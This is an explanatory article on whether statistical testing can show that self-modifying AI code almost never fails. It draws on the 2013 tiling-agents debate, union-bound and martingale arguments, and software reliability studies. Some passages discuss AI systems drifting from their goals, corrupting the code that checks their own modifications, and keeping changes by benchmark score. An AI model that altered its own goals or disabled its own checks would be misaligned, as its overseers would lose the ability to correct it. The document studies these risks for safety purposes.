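# Can statistical testing show that self-modifying AI code almost never fails?

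## What was claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Self-modifying software changes its own code. An AI system that does this might rewrite the part of itself that searches for plans, test the new version, keep it, and let it write the next one. Any such change can go wrong. A mistake in changing the code that stores the system's goals could be permanent, because the damaged system would then judge all later changes. Engineers have two broad ways to check a change before keeping it. They can run the new code on many sample cases and reason statistically from the results, or they can prove mathematically that the code meets a requirement. In June 2013, an argument began over how much safety statistical testing can provide.

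### The exchange

The discussion began under Yudkowsky (2013), *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site much concerned with AI risk. In the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a draft paper he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff on "tiling" agents. These agents approve the building of successors much like themselves, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

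The post explained why the paper relied on formal logic. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid adding new catastrophic risk with every self-modification, though he did not hope for absolute safety. He concluded that statistical testing does not suit modifications that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to code that affects how the system represents or interprets its goals. His example of statistical testing was an evolutionary algorithm that scores candidates by their average performance on a set of test problems. Proofs, by contrast, are as strong as their axioms, and if the axioms are true, each new proof adds no significant risk. He claimed only that something like proof might suit certain types of self-modification, at some stages of development, inside the highly predictable environment of a computer chip.

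A commenter, very likely Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, found this confusing. The commenter wrote that many statistical methods output what are essentially proofs, in the form "probability of a failure existing is at most 10^(-100)", and asked why that would not be enough.

Yudkowsky asked what test could produce such a figure for a generic problem without trying 10^100 examples. He made an exception for some mathematical problems, where each trial has an independent 50% chance of exposing an object that lacks the desired property. For other problems, he argued, a tester with fewer than 10^100 trials cannot rule out a failure that rare. Even a tester with 10^100 samples would have to assume that they came from exactly the same distribution as the situations in real use, "down to the 100th decimal place".

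The commenter answered that it depends on the kind of guarantee one wants. Far fewer samples can give that much confidence in a statement such as "X and Y differ in mean by at most 0.01", provided the samples are independent or nearly so. Neither statistics nor proof can do much with problems that have no structure at all. Anyone who expects enough mathematical structure to prove strong things about self-modification should also expect some structure that statistics can use.

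Yudkowsky replied that he would accept a conditionally independent failure probability of 10^-100 per self-modification from statistical techniques if their assumptions were true: "I'll take it and not be picky about the source". He expected the "true assumptions" part to be the obstacle. He did know one way to get such numbers without sampling, which was to start from transistors that each fail very rarely, then prove that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong.

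This position is softer than the post's dismissal of statistical testing for dangerous modifications. A few comments later, Yudkowsky was willing to accept a statistical figure and doubted only that anyone could supply one honestly.

Steinhardt and Yudkowsky discussed the matter again at a meeting transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Steinhardt had the impression that Yudkowsky did not trust any sort of statistical guarantee. "I trust statistical guarantees to do what the guarantee actually says," Yudkowsky replied; he was suspicious of stretching them any further. This time he set a much lower standard, saying he would be happy with a 99.999% chance that a superintelligent system works. But he did not believe statistical testing could establish even 90%, so the disagreement did not depend on exactly how much reliability was required. Luke Muehlhauser,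 then MIRI's director, described a mixed approach, like that of engineers sending a robot to Mars, who test some parts statistically, prove properties of others, and build in spare hardware. He thought testing would have a smaller role for superintelligence, because the system would operate in conditions so unlike those of the tests.

### What counts as self-modification

Yampolskiy (2015), who surveyed the types of self-improving software, writes that people have wanted to build it since the beginnings of computer science. The simplest example is a program that opens its own source file, changes a line and runs the result.

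Current self-modifying systems use language models. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edits its own agent system, the code that manages calls to a language model and gives it tools. Its score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, rose from 17% to 53%. Other researchers have let coding agents edit their own codebases and produce a tree of modified versions. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) write in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the usual strategies for growing such a tree favour versions that score higher on software engineering benchmarks. These benchmark scores are similar to the average score on test problems that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2013. Agents can also rewrite the instructions they start each task with, save notes to read later, or write themselves new tools. These changes alter the system's behaviour without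 changing the weights of the underlying model (the numbers set by training).

In the tiling-agents thread, Steinhardt objected that MIRI's picture of AI treated self-modification as a separate category, when a system that learns in almost any way already modifies itself. A neural network, for example, changes its own weights throughout training.

Elsewhere in the thread, Yudkowsky used the word more narrowly, only for a system that edits its own low-level algorithms through high-level deliberation, and offered "fzoom" as a substitute for anyone who disliked that usage. Changing one's diet in order to think better would not count. At the meeting he distinguished a code change from learning a new thing within a clearly defined set of algorithms. One commenter in the thread gave the example of a calculator: typing in a number changes its memory but not its rules for handling numbers. The distinction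 is harder to draw for a general-purpose computer, which keeps programs in memory as well. A fixed machine can run a simulated machine that rewrites its own rules, and whether the rules have changed then depends on which machine one considers. Another commenter made this point and admitted to having no formal definition that avoids this problem.

The wide sense is more useful for testing, because a bad prompt can ruin an agent just as bad code can. A *modification* is any single change that a system makes to its own code, weights, prompts or tools and keeps. A *gate* is the procedure for deciding whether to keep a change. In today's self-improving agents, the gate is often just a benchmark score.

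### The terms, on one small example

Suppose an agent replaces one of its routines with a new one that takes a whole number n and returns n + 1. The machine stores each number in 32 bits, so it can hold whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. When n is 4,294,967,295, n + 1 doesn't fit, and the routine returns 0.

The *failure rate* is the probability that a system fails on one use drawn from a stated distribution of uses. If every number that can be stored is equally likely, this routine has a failure rate of one in 4,294,967,296, or about 2.3 × 10^-10.

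The failure rate depends on the distribution of inputs. Programmers often use the largest storable number as a marker for "no value here". If one in a hundred of the inputs the agent handles in its daily work is that marker, the same routine fails once in a hundred uses. The distribution of situations that a system meets in real use is its *operational distribution*, and it may be very different from the test distribution.

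Test cases are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when each comes from the same distribution and does not depend on the others. Picking every n afresh with a random number generator satisfies this, but picking one at random and then trying its neighbours does not, because the neighbours depend on the first pick. In the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky compared test cases to draws from a barrel. If the draws are i.i.d. and a thousand have gone well, he would trust the next one to have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. He worried about a developer who tries something 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the world, because the last trial comes from a different distribution.

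Now take a worse version of the routine, one that forgets to carry, so that 19 becomes 10. It fails on every number that ends in 9, roughly one in ten. A tester who wants to support the claim "this routine fails less than one time in ten" draws 44 numbers at random and accepts the claim if the routine gets them all right. A routine that fails one time in ten will slip through with probability 0.9^44, which is just under 1%. That is the *error level* of the test: the probability that it accepts the claim although the claim is false. One minus the error level is the confidence, in this case 99%. (The error level is not the probability that the claim is false once the routine has passed. That depends also on how likely a bad routine was in the first place.)

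A *proof from axioms* works without samples. The ordinary axioms of arithmetic imply that n + 1 is greater than n for every whole number n, so nobody has to test individual numbers. The statement is still false on the 32-bit machine, where adding 1 to the largest number gives 0. The proof is valid, but its axioms describe numbers without an upper limit, and the machine has one. In this sense a proof is only as strong as its axioms, and the axioms in question include those about hardware. One commenter in the thread remarked that a computer running a theorem prover goes wrong far more often than once in 10^100.

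"Conditionally independent failure probability" means the new chance of failure that a step adds, given that all earlier steps and all shared assumptions held. If an agent proves a thousand modifications correct from the same axioms, the chance that those axioms are wrong is a single risk shared by all the proofs. If it instead adopts each modification after a test that lets a harmful change through 1% of the time, every harmful change it tests adds a new risk. These new risks accumulate over a long series of modifications, which is why Yudkowsky, who was thinking of a billion of them, asked for a figure per modification.

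### Two meanings of 10^-100

Much of the argument depends on the difference between how often a program fails and how often a test of that program would mislead us. If the test would mislead us once in 10^100 times, it doesn't follow that the program fails once in 10^100 uses.

Both contain the same number, a failure rate of 10^-100. The observable universe holds about 10^80 atoms. If each atom had run the program once a second since the Big Bang, there would have been about 4 × 10^97 runs, and the chance of even one failure would be less than half of one per cent.

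As the error level of a test, though, 10^-100 is easy to reach. A fair coin has a smaller chance than that of landing heads 333 times in a row. The tester with the n + 1 routine can reach it by drawing 2,186 random numbers instead of 44, since 0.9^2186 is less than 10^-100, and a computer would finish the test in a moment. If the draws really were i.i.d., the tester can then be nearly certain that the routine fails less than one time in ten. The version that rolls over at the top will almost always pass this test, and correctly, because it does fail less than one time in ten. Its failure rate is still 2.3 × 10^-10, which is about 10^90 times larger than 10^-100.

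The commenter's example about two means differing by at most 0.01 belongs with the second sentence, because the tiny number measures how far to trust the comparison and doesn't shrink the 0.01. The same is true of a reply elsewhere in the thread. One participant had tried to show that even a 10^-100 chance of failure might be too high, by imagining 1% of the universe turned into computers that produce some 10^40 inventions on the scale of advanced AI, which would raise the total risk to 10^-60. The reply was that the 100 could easily be made a 400. This is true of coin tosses, and takes only four times as many. Yudkowsky, however, had asked for the probability that a modification ruins the system, and his first objection, about needing 10^100 examples, was to estimating that kind of probability from a sample. The phrase that started the dispute, "probability of a failure existing", can be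 read as either kind of probability.

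## How reliable must each modification be if there are a billion of them?

Yudkowsky wrote of "a billion successive self-modifications" in the comments under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A billion is a round number, and the calculation works for any other number.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose each modification has probability p of ruining the system, given that none of the earlier ones did. The system survives the first modification with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance that one of the N modifications ruins it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

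Adding up the modifications' chances of failing gives a rougher figure that is easier to use. If each of a hundred modifications has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%. The sum may be too high, because it double-counts cases in which two modifications fail, but it is never too low. Statisticians call this the union bound. For N modifications that each fail with probability p, the bound is Np, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent and Np is small, the bound is also very close to the exact answer, which is 9.5% in this example.

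For a billion modifications, the two formulas give these results:

| Chance of ruin per modification (p) | Union bound (Np) | Chance of ruin over a billion modifications |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 10 (no use, since it is above 1) | 99.995% |
| 10^-9 | 1 | 63% |
| 10^-10 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10^-11 | 1% | just under 1% |
| 10^-100 | 10^-91 | 10^-91 |

If each of a billion modifications has a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, the system is more likely to fail than not. To keep the total risk to 1%, the risk per modification has to be about 10^-11, or one in 100 billion. Bristol University researcher Benja Fallenstein used the same figure in an interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013). A risk below that figure at each step would be sufficient for a 99% chance of success, though not strictly necessary.

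Yudkowsky overstated the problem in another LessWrong discussion, where he wrote that over a billion modifications "any conditionally independent probability will sum to ~1". A one-in-a-million chance of failure per modification would produce about a thousand failures, but a chance of 10^-11 would sum to only about 0.01. Any constant chance of ruin, however small, will eventually ruin a system that modifies itself forever, but ruin can still be unlikely within a billion modifications.

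The figure of 10^-100 is therefore 89 powers of ten stricter than the argument requires. At that rate, a system could make 10^98 modifications before its total risk reached 1%. Nobody in the debate had calculated that figure from the number of modifications.

The commenter who imagined 1% of the universe turned into computers was in effect arguing that there could be far more than a billion steps. That much of the universe has about 10^78 atoms and a human body has about 10^28, so there is enough matter for 10^50 computers of human size. The commenter assumed that the 10^10 or so humans who have ever lived will produce between one and ten inventions on the scale of advanced AI. If the computers do no better for their mass, the result is the commenter's figure of 10^40 inventions. A total risk of 1% then requires a risk of 10^-42 for each invention, or 10^-51 for each modification if every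 invention takes a billion modifications. The commenter later called the calculation silly, but it shows how the requirement depends on how long the system lasts and how far it spreads, since ten times as many steps require a p ten times smaller.

### What if the chances shrink?

The table assumes the same p at every step, but another commenter in the tiling-agents thread pointed out that p could fall from one step to the next. If the chances of failure are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, they add up to about 1.1% at most, no matter how many steps there are.

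The chances of failure could shrink much more slowly than that. If the chance at step k is 1% divided by k squared, the total chance of failure stays below 1.7% forever. If it is 1% divided by k, the sum of the chances has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that the chance of failure after a billion steps is only about 19%.

Yudkowsky asked what would make them shrink. He could imagine it happening over a long period if humanity or less capable AIs solved many problems for the system, but he found both the amount of help and the time required implausible. He also thought it absurd that anyone could know such things well enough to put numbers on them. The commenter replied that the Chinese economy had stagnated for a long time and then grown almost continuously, and expected an AI's goals to become more stable in the same way. The analogy is weak because an economy can recover from a bad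 decade, whereas the failures that worried Yudkowsky are permanent.

A participant in a different LessWrong discussion suggested a better mechanism, in which a system that gains computing power could use more of it to check each change. But the system would need a reason to do so. The participant also noted that a designer could just as well write a system that accepts a 10^-10 risk every time and uses the extra computing power for something else. That system has a 9.5% chance of ruin over its first billion modifications and is almost certain to fail within its first hundred billion.

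There is also a limit to how much shrinking can help. If the total risk over a billion steps is 1%, the average risk per step has to be about 10^-11, however unevenly it falls. At most about ten million of the billion steps can carry a risk as high as 10^-9. In the commenter's own sequence, which seems so lenient at the start, the chance of failure has to be down to 10^-11 at the tenth modification and 10^-100 at the ninety-ninth. What a developer gains is permission to take larger risks with a few early modifications, perhaps while people are still watching each one. (Some recent gates for self-improving agents share out a fixed total in this way, which their designers call a risk budget.)

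### Flaws that the steps share

Modifications made by one system have a common source, so their failures may not be independent. A participant in the same discussion argued that the design either has a flaw that corrupts some fraction of its modifications or it doesn't. If that is right, each success is evidence about later modifications.

Suppose a design has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that makes one modification in five fail, and is perfectly safe without it. The first modification then has a 10% chance of failing. Over a billion modifications, the chance of at least one failure is 50%, because a design with the flaw will almost certainly fail at some point. Treating each modification as an independent 10% risk would wrongly imply that failure is almost certain.

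If the first ten modifications go well, the probability that the design is flawed drops from 50% to about 10%, because a flawed design would get that far only about 11% of the time. The chance that the next modification fails drops from 10% to about 2%. This is one answer to Yudkowsky's question about what could make the chances shrink. They shrink because observers have learned more about the system, even though the system itself has not become any safer.

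Early successes are weak evidence against rare flaws, as the participant also said, though they are good evidence against flaws that cause frequent failures. If the flaw ruins only one modification in a million, ten successes leave the probability of a flaw at almost exactly 50%. It would take about 4.6 million successes in a row to bring it down to 1%. Yet over a billion modifications, such a flaw is practically certain to cause a failure.

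The reasoning also assumes that observers can tell a success from a failure, which is hard if a modification changes a system's goals but not yet its behavior. And it assumes that later steps resemble earlier ones. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates this problem with the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that went silent in 1993, just before it was due to enter orbit. Lessons from earlier probes may have kept the mission from failing even sooner, but those probes were not exactly like the Mars Observer, and the lessons did not carry over reliably enough. Similarly, a self-modifying system's ten-millionth version may have little in common with its tenth. A false assumption behind every step would be another kind of shared flaw, and could invalidate proofs as well as tests.

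### Mistakes that a later version repairs

Another critic of Yudkowsky's argument disputed that a bug would persist through a billion modifications without anyone finding it. The critic suggested that the fourth or tenth version of the design might fix it, or that a half-finished agent might work well enough to repair itself as it grew smarter and learned more about its intended purpose.

The failure probability p should count only the failures that nobody ever repairs. Suppose that one modification in a million introduces a serious fault, and that later checks catch all but one in 100,000 of these faults. The chance of a permanent fault is then 10^-11 per modification and about 1% over a billion modifications, even though no single modification was especially reliable.

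The reply was that a bug might be in the code that decides how the system modifies itself. A system that has started mislabeling bugs is not especially likely to find that one, and may add more. Such bugs matter a great deal even if they are uncommon. If one in a thousand of the serious faults in the example is in the checking code and disables it, those faults alone add 10^-9 to the risk per modification, and the total risk rises from 1% to about 63%.

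The critic claimed only that the argument for near-certain failure was wrong, not that repair was inevitable. Another participant then distinguished errors in competence from errors in goals. Errors that make a system less competent may well get corrected, because almost any goal is easier to reach with working code. It is harder to see what would steer a system back to a particular goal after it had drifted to another. The system could learn what its designers had intended but treat it like the mass of the Moon, as a fact that gives it no reason to act differently. So the possibility of repair is a good reason to accept a higher p for faults in, say, a planning routine, but not for faults in the goals or the gate.

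### Steinhardt's martingale

Steinhardt accepted that long sequences need some protection against accumulating risk, but thought mathematical logic wasn't the only way to provide it. His first choice was a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. In Steinhardt's proposal, any step towards failure would be "counterbalanced in probability by a step away from failure". The chance of failure could then stay low over extremely long periods, even with real randomness at every step.

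When another participant asked what the random quantity would be, Fallenstein offered an interpretation. Imagine a civilisation that wants to survive forever, and let X be the share of the universe's resources that it controls. If X ever falls to 0, the civilisation is finished. For an AI, replace the share of resources with some score for the quality of the system, chosen so that a catastrophe happens exactly when the score reaches 0. The argument then runs as follows:

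1. X always lies between 0 and 1, and if it reaches 0 it stays there.
2. At every step, the expected next value of X is at least its present value. It follows that the expected value at any later time is also at least the present value.
3. Since X is never more than 1, its expected value cannot be greater than the probability that it is above 0. (A score that is 0 half the time cannot average more than 0.5.)
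4. The probability that X is still above 0 at any later time, however distant, is therefore at least the present value of X.

A system that starts with a score of 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never failing, no matter how many modifications it makes.

X is a submartingale, because its expected value never falls. Fallenstein called it a supermartingale, which is a process whose expected value never rises, and Steinhardt pointed out the mistake. The quantity Y = 1 − X is a supermartingale that equals 1 at failure and 0 at success. If Y starts at 0.01, Ville's inequality implies that the chance it ever reaches 1 is at most 0.01.

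If a system has a score of 0.99 and a modification has a 0.1% chance of destroying it, success must raise the score to about 0.991 to keep the expected score from falling. The system can make about ten such modifications before its score reaches 1, at which point it can take no risk at all. So if every modification either destroys the system or improves it, the martingale permits the same total risk as the simple sum did. It permits more when a bad modification lowers the score only part of the way, because the system may still recover. Even so, the movements must be small. For a score that starts at 0.99 and never falls on average, the squares of all its movements have an expected sum of at most 0.02, which over a billion steps means a typical movement of less than five millionths. In the interview, Fallenstein described the gain as permission to take slightly larger risks under certain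 circumstances.

Fallenstein's main objection was that the martingale condition seemed to restate the goal. The goal was already a positive probability that the system never fails, and the condition makes that a little more specific without explaining how to achieve it. The mathematics supports the objection. Let X be the probability, given all the information so far, that the system never fails. For any system, X automatically meets every condition on the list, and the argument then proves only that the chance of never failing is at least itself. To learn anything, one needs a different score, which someone can calculate at each step without already knowing whether the system will eventually fail.

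Yudkowsky also didn't see where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. He thought testing could supply them only if the cases were i.i.d., because otherwise "every context shift breaks the guarantee". Steinhardt answered that not all statistical tests require i.i.d. data.

To the charge of restating the problem, he replied that a restatement can be valuable when it suggests what to try. He imagined a rule under which a system may take a risk only if it expects to gain information that will reduce future risks. One could write down a single function that combines the danger to humanity with the system's knowledge of the world and of what people want, and forbid any action that raises its expected value. The expectation would use probabilities that there was reason to think well calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the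 time.)

This is a real research suggestion, and similar functions exist for simpler systems. The energy of a swinging pendulum with friction only decreases, so an engineer can be sure, without following every swing, that it will not swing higher than it began. Nobody in the thread had such a function for an AI's goals. Checking the condition would still require tiny numbers. If the expected score falls by 10^-9 at each step, a billion steps can eliminate the guarantee. To lose no more than 1%, a developer must know that the average fall is below 10^-11 per step, the same figure as in the table. A martingale can replace the requirement that nearly every modification be harmless with a requirement that harm and benefit balance almost perfectly. In Muehlhauser's interview, Fallenstein concluded that even with this flexibility, a system would need extremely high confidence in most of its rewrites,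 and that formally verified proof was the only known way to reach that confidence.

### A person who makes a billion edits

People learn and change their minds without any proofs, and mostly remain recognisably themselves. Muehlhauser raised this with Fallenstein by describing a hypothetical John Doe, who feels sure that with enough time and computing power he could modify himself repeatedly and keep his original goals. Fallenstein thought Doe was probably wrong, because the changes people can make to themselves today don't alter the brain's design and are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. Muehlhauser added that his own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism changed how he handled evidence and argument but, as far as anyone knows, none of his brain's core algorithms.

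In a later exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein imagined a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a working copy of his brain in software, that tries to become superintelligent while keeping his values. It attempts billions of mostly small changes, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which ones are safe. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either end up with very different values or stop working, or else realise how much confidence each change required and give up on making a billion of them. A convincing argument that ordinary reasoning was enough to make the changes safely would have shifted Fallenstein's view of how much the logical obstacles matter in practice.

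The arithmetic supports Fallenstein's argument if the edits are final. Someone careful enough that only one edit in a million is disastrous would still make about a thousand disastrous edits in a billion. But the emulation is software, so it could keep an unedited copy of itself to examine each new version and restore the old one if necessary. Its survival would then depend on whether the unedited copy can recognise a change in values in a mind much more capable than its own, and the thought experiment cannot settle that.

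Steinhardt did not think the emulation captured their disagreement. He objected that MIRI's case for studying these obstacles was very abstract and lacked concrete examples, while the examples he knew from his own work in AI and program verification suggested the opposite.

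## How low a failure rate can failure-free testing show?

If a system is going to modify itself a billion times, the acceptable risk per modification is only about 10^-11. When a developer tests whether new code is this reliable, the best possible result is no failures. How strongly that result supports the claim depends on the number of test cases.

### The zero-failure bound

A program with a failure rate of p passes n i.i.d. tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To support the claim "the failure rate is below p" at an error level of α, a tester must run enough tests that a program with a failure rate of p or worse would pass them all with probability at most α:

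(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the tester needs about ln(1/α)/p clean tests, or about 3/p for an error level of 5% and 4.6/p for 1%. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that uses the same multiples. For the standard's strictest level, which starts at 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour, the table gives 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 billion at 99%.

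In this formula, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of 1/α but in direct proportion to 1/p. A small error level is therefore cheap, and a small failure rate is expensive:

| Claim: the failure rate is below | Clean tests at error level 5% | Clean tests at error level 10^-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 23,000 |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 2.3 million |
| 10^-11 | 3 × 10^11 | 2.3 × 10^13 |
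| 10^-100 | 3 × 10^100 | 2.3 × 10^102 |

Reducing the error level from 5% to 10^-100 multiplies the number of tests needed by 77, while reducing the failure rate to be shown from 1% to 10^-100 multiplies it by about 10^98. Yudkowsky's objection that this would take 10^100 examples was therefore correct for claims of failure rates this low.

A program that fails on average once in n uses has about a 37% chance of passing n tests, and one that fails once in 10n uses has about a 90% chance. A million tests without a failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of one in ten million.

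Showing a failure rate of 10^-11 per run would take 3 × 10^11 tests, which 10,000 machines could run in about five weeks at ten tests a second each. But the 10^-11 in the previous section was a risk per modification, and the new code may run many times. If it runs a million times and any failure is fatal, the failure rate per run has to be about 10^-17. The error level also has to shrink, to 10^-11 per decision, to keep the chance of any false acceptance in a billion decisions to 1% even if every proposed modification is bad. Together these requirements come to about 2.5 × 10^18 tests for each modification, or 800,000 years on the same machines. Daniels and Tudor point out that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, and that any change restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the old data.

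### A million years of flight testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation for aircraft controls and other life-critical software. Engineers usually required such systems to have a failure probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 on a mission of one to ten hours. Even at a rate of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, according to a figure quoted by Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

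Software does not wear out, but Butler and Finelli argued that it still has a failure rate because its inputs arrive randomly and some of them trigger a design fault. If each input has the same probability p of triggering a fault, and K inputs arrive each hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). A flight control program might receive ten inputs a second, or 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. To keep the risk of failure for the whole flight to 10^-9, p must be below 2.78 × 10^-15.

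A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure:

| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even this is optimistic, because one failure is weak evidence. If a test stops at the first failure and has a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, then more than half the time it will accept a system that fails ten times as often. Waiting for three failures reduces the chance of accepting the worse system to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. A failure-free test at the 5% level would take the same time.

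Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They thought this would rarely help, since such systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers also need time to check the answers.

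Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. A million simulated copies could complete 3 × 10^10 hours in about three and a half years, or sooner if they ran faster than real time. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the oracle, the procedure that decides if an answer is right, can be trusted. If the oracle misses one kind of failure, running more tests won't reveal it.

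They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper. People had cited it as showing that no one can demonstrate a software failure probability below a fixed limit, often 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand. They had meant only that each claim requires a certain amount of testing, which readers could compare with the amount they could do. Such figures do describe common practice. A book chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, estimates that random testing can show failure rates down to about 10^-4 per hour of operation, and often only to nearer 10^-3. Requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand, while a newer reactor design proposed for Britain needed 10^-9.

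### Why fixing the bugs does not close the gap

A record of steady improvement as programmers fix bugs might seem to justify more confidence than a test of the final version alone. To use that record, reliability-growth models fit a curve to the times between failures, then extrapolate to estimate the failure rate of the latest version.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to get it below 2.78 × 10^-15. But they can only remove a bug after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd would take about 10^14 test cases to appear, or 340,000 years at ten a second. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. A slower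 system that receives one input a minute, tested at a thousand times its normal speed, would still need 19 to 66 years. All these figures assume that the curve fitted to the first few bugs remains accurate at failure rates nobody has observed.

Littlewood and Strigini explained that debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure; after 130 failures, it was 70 times. In another data set, from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

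A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it might be than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to be confident that this had not happened was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. A self-modifying system has the same problem, because its latest modification has been running for the least time.

### What a clean record implies about the future

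Someone about to rely on a program that has passed its tests wants to know how likely it is to fail, which the error level does not give. To calculate this probability, they need a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that describes what they believed before the test. They then use Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who has no idea what the failure rate is, and treats all values as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will run for another t hours without one is

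t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand without failure is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is only about 0.1%. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have a 50% chance of a billion more.

A more confident prior lets the same test support a lower failure rate, but something other than the test has to justify that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to give a program a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after a failure-free test of a thousand hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to start with a probability of 45.8%. The test raised it to 50%, so almost all of the final confidence came from the prior.

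They considered whether a good development method could justify such a prior. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer initially knew nothing about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes there is still about an 8% chance of failure. We can apply the same formula to a system's own modifications by treating each as another product of one method. An observer would need to have seen about 100 billion harmless modifications for the chance that the next one is ruinous to fall to 10^-11.

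### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can honestly specify a whole prior. An engineer might be 90% sure that a system meets its design target but have no opinion on how the other 10% is distributed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

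Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the design target, and wants to show that it is below some larger number p. The least favourable prior after a clean record puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at p. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

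θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In the paper's example, p is the 2013 fatality rate of human drivers in the United States, 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile, and the design target is a hundred times lower. The classical zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car met its target needs 69 million miles, while one who was 10% sure needs 476 million.

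So a strong prior reduced the testing to a quarter, but the miles required still grow in proportion to 1/p. For a claim of 10^-100, the same 90% prior would still require about 7.5 × 10^99 tests. No amount of failure-free driving supports a bound below the target ε, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow the true rate to be exactly ε.

These methods can require much more testing than a standard prior that looks neutral. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, took a case in which a uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands to give a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. They kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and found that the least favourable prior consistent with those probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands.

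They also analysed an assessor who thinks a program may be perfect. If the assessor gives this a probability of 90% and has seen k clean runs, then by their formula the chance of another k clean runs is at least 97%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. But the guaranteed chance that the next 1,000k runs will all be clean is only about 90%, because the program may have a fault too rare to have appeared in the record but common enough to appear later. Over that many runs, the tests add almost nothing to the assessor's prior.

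#### After a change of version

Zhao and colleagues also asked how much a failure-free record still counts after the system changes. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. It can need more because the assessor had a strong independent reason to trust the old version, but has only the comparison as a reason to trust the new one.

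*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar study in which the same vehicle moved from winter to summer driving. For an assessor who was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving soon stopped helping. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

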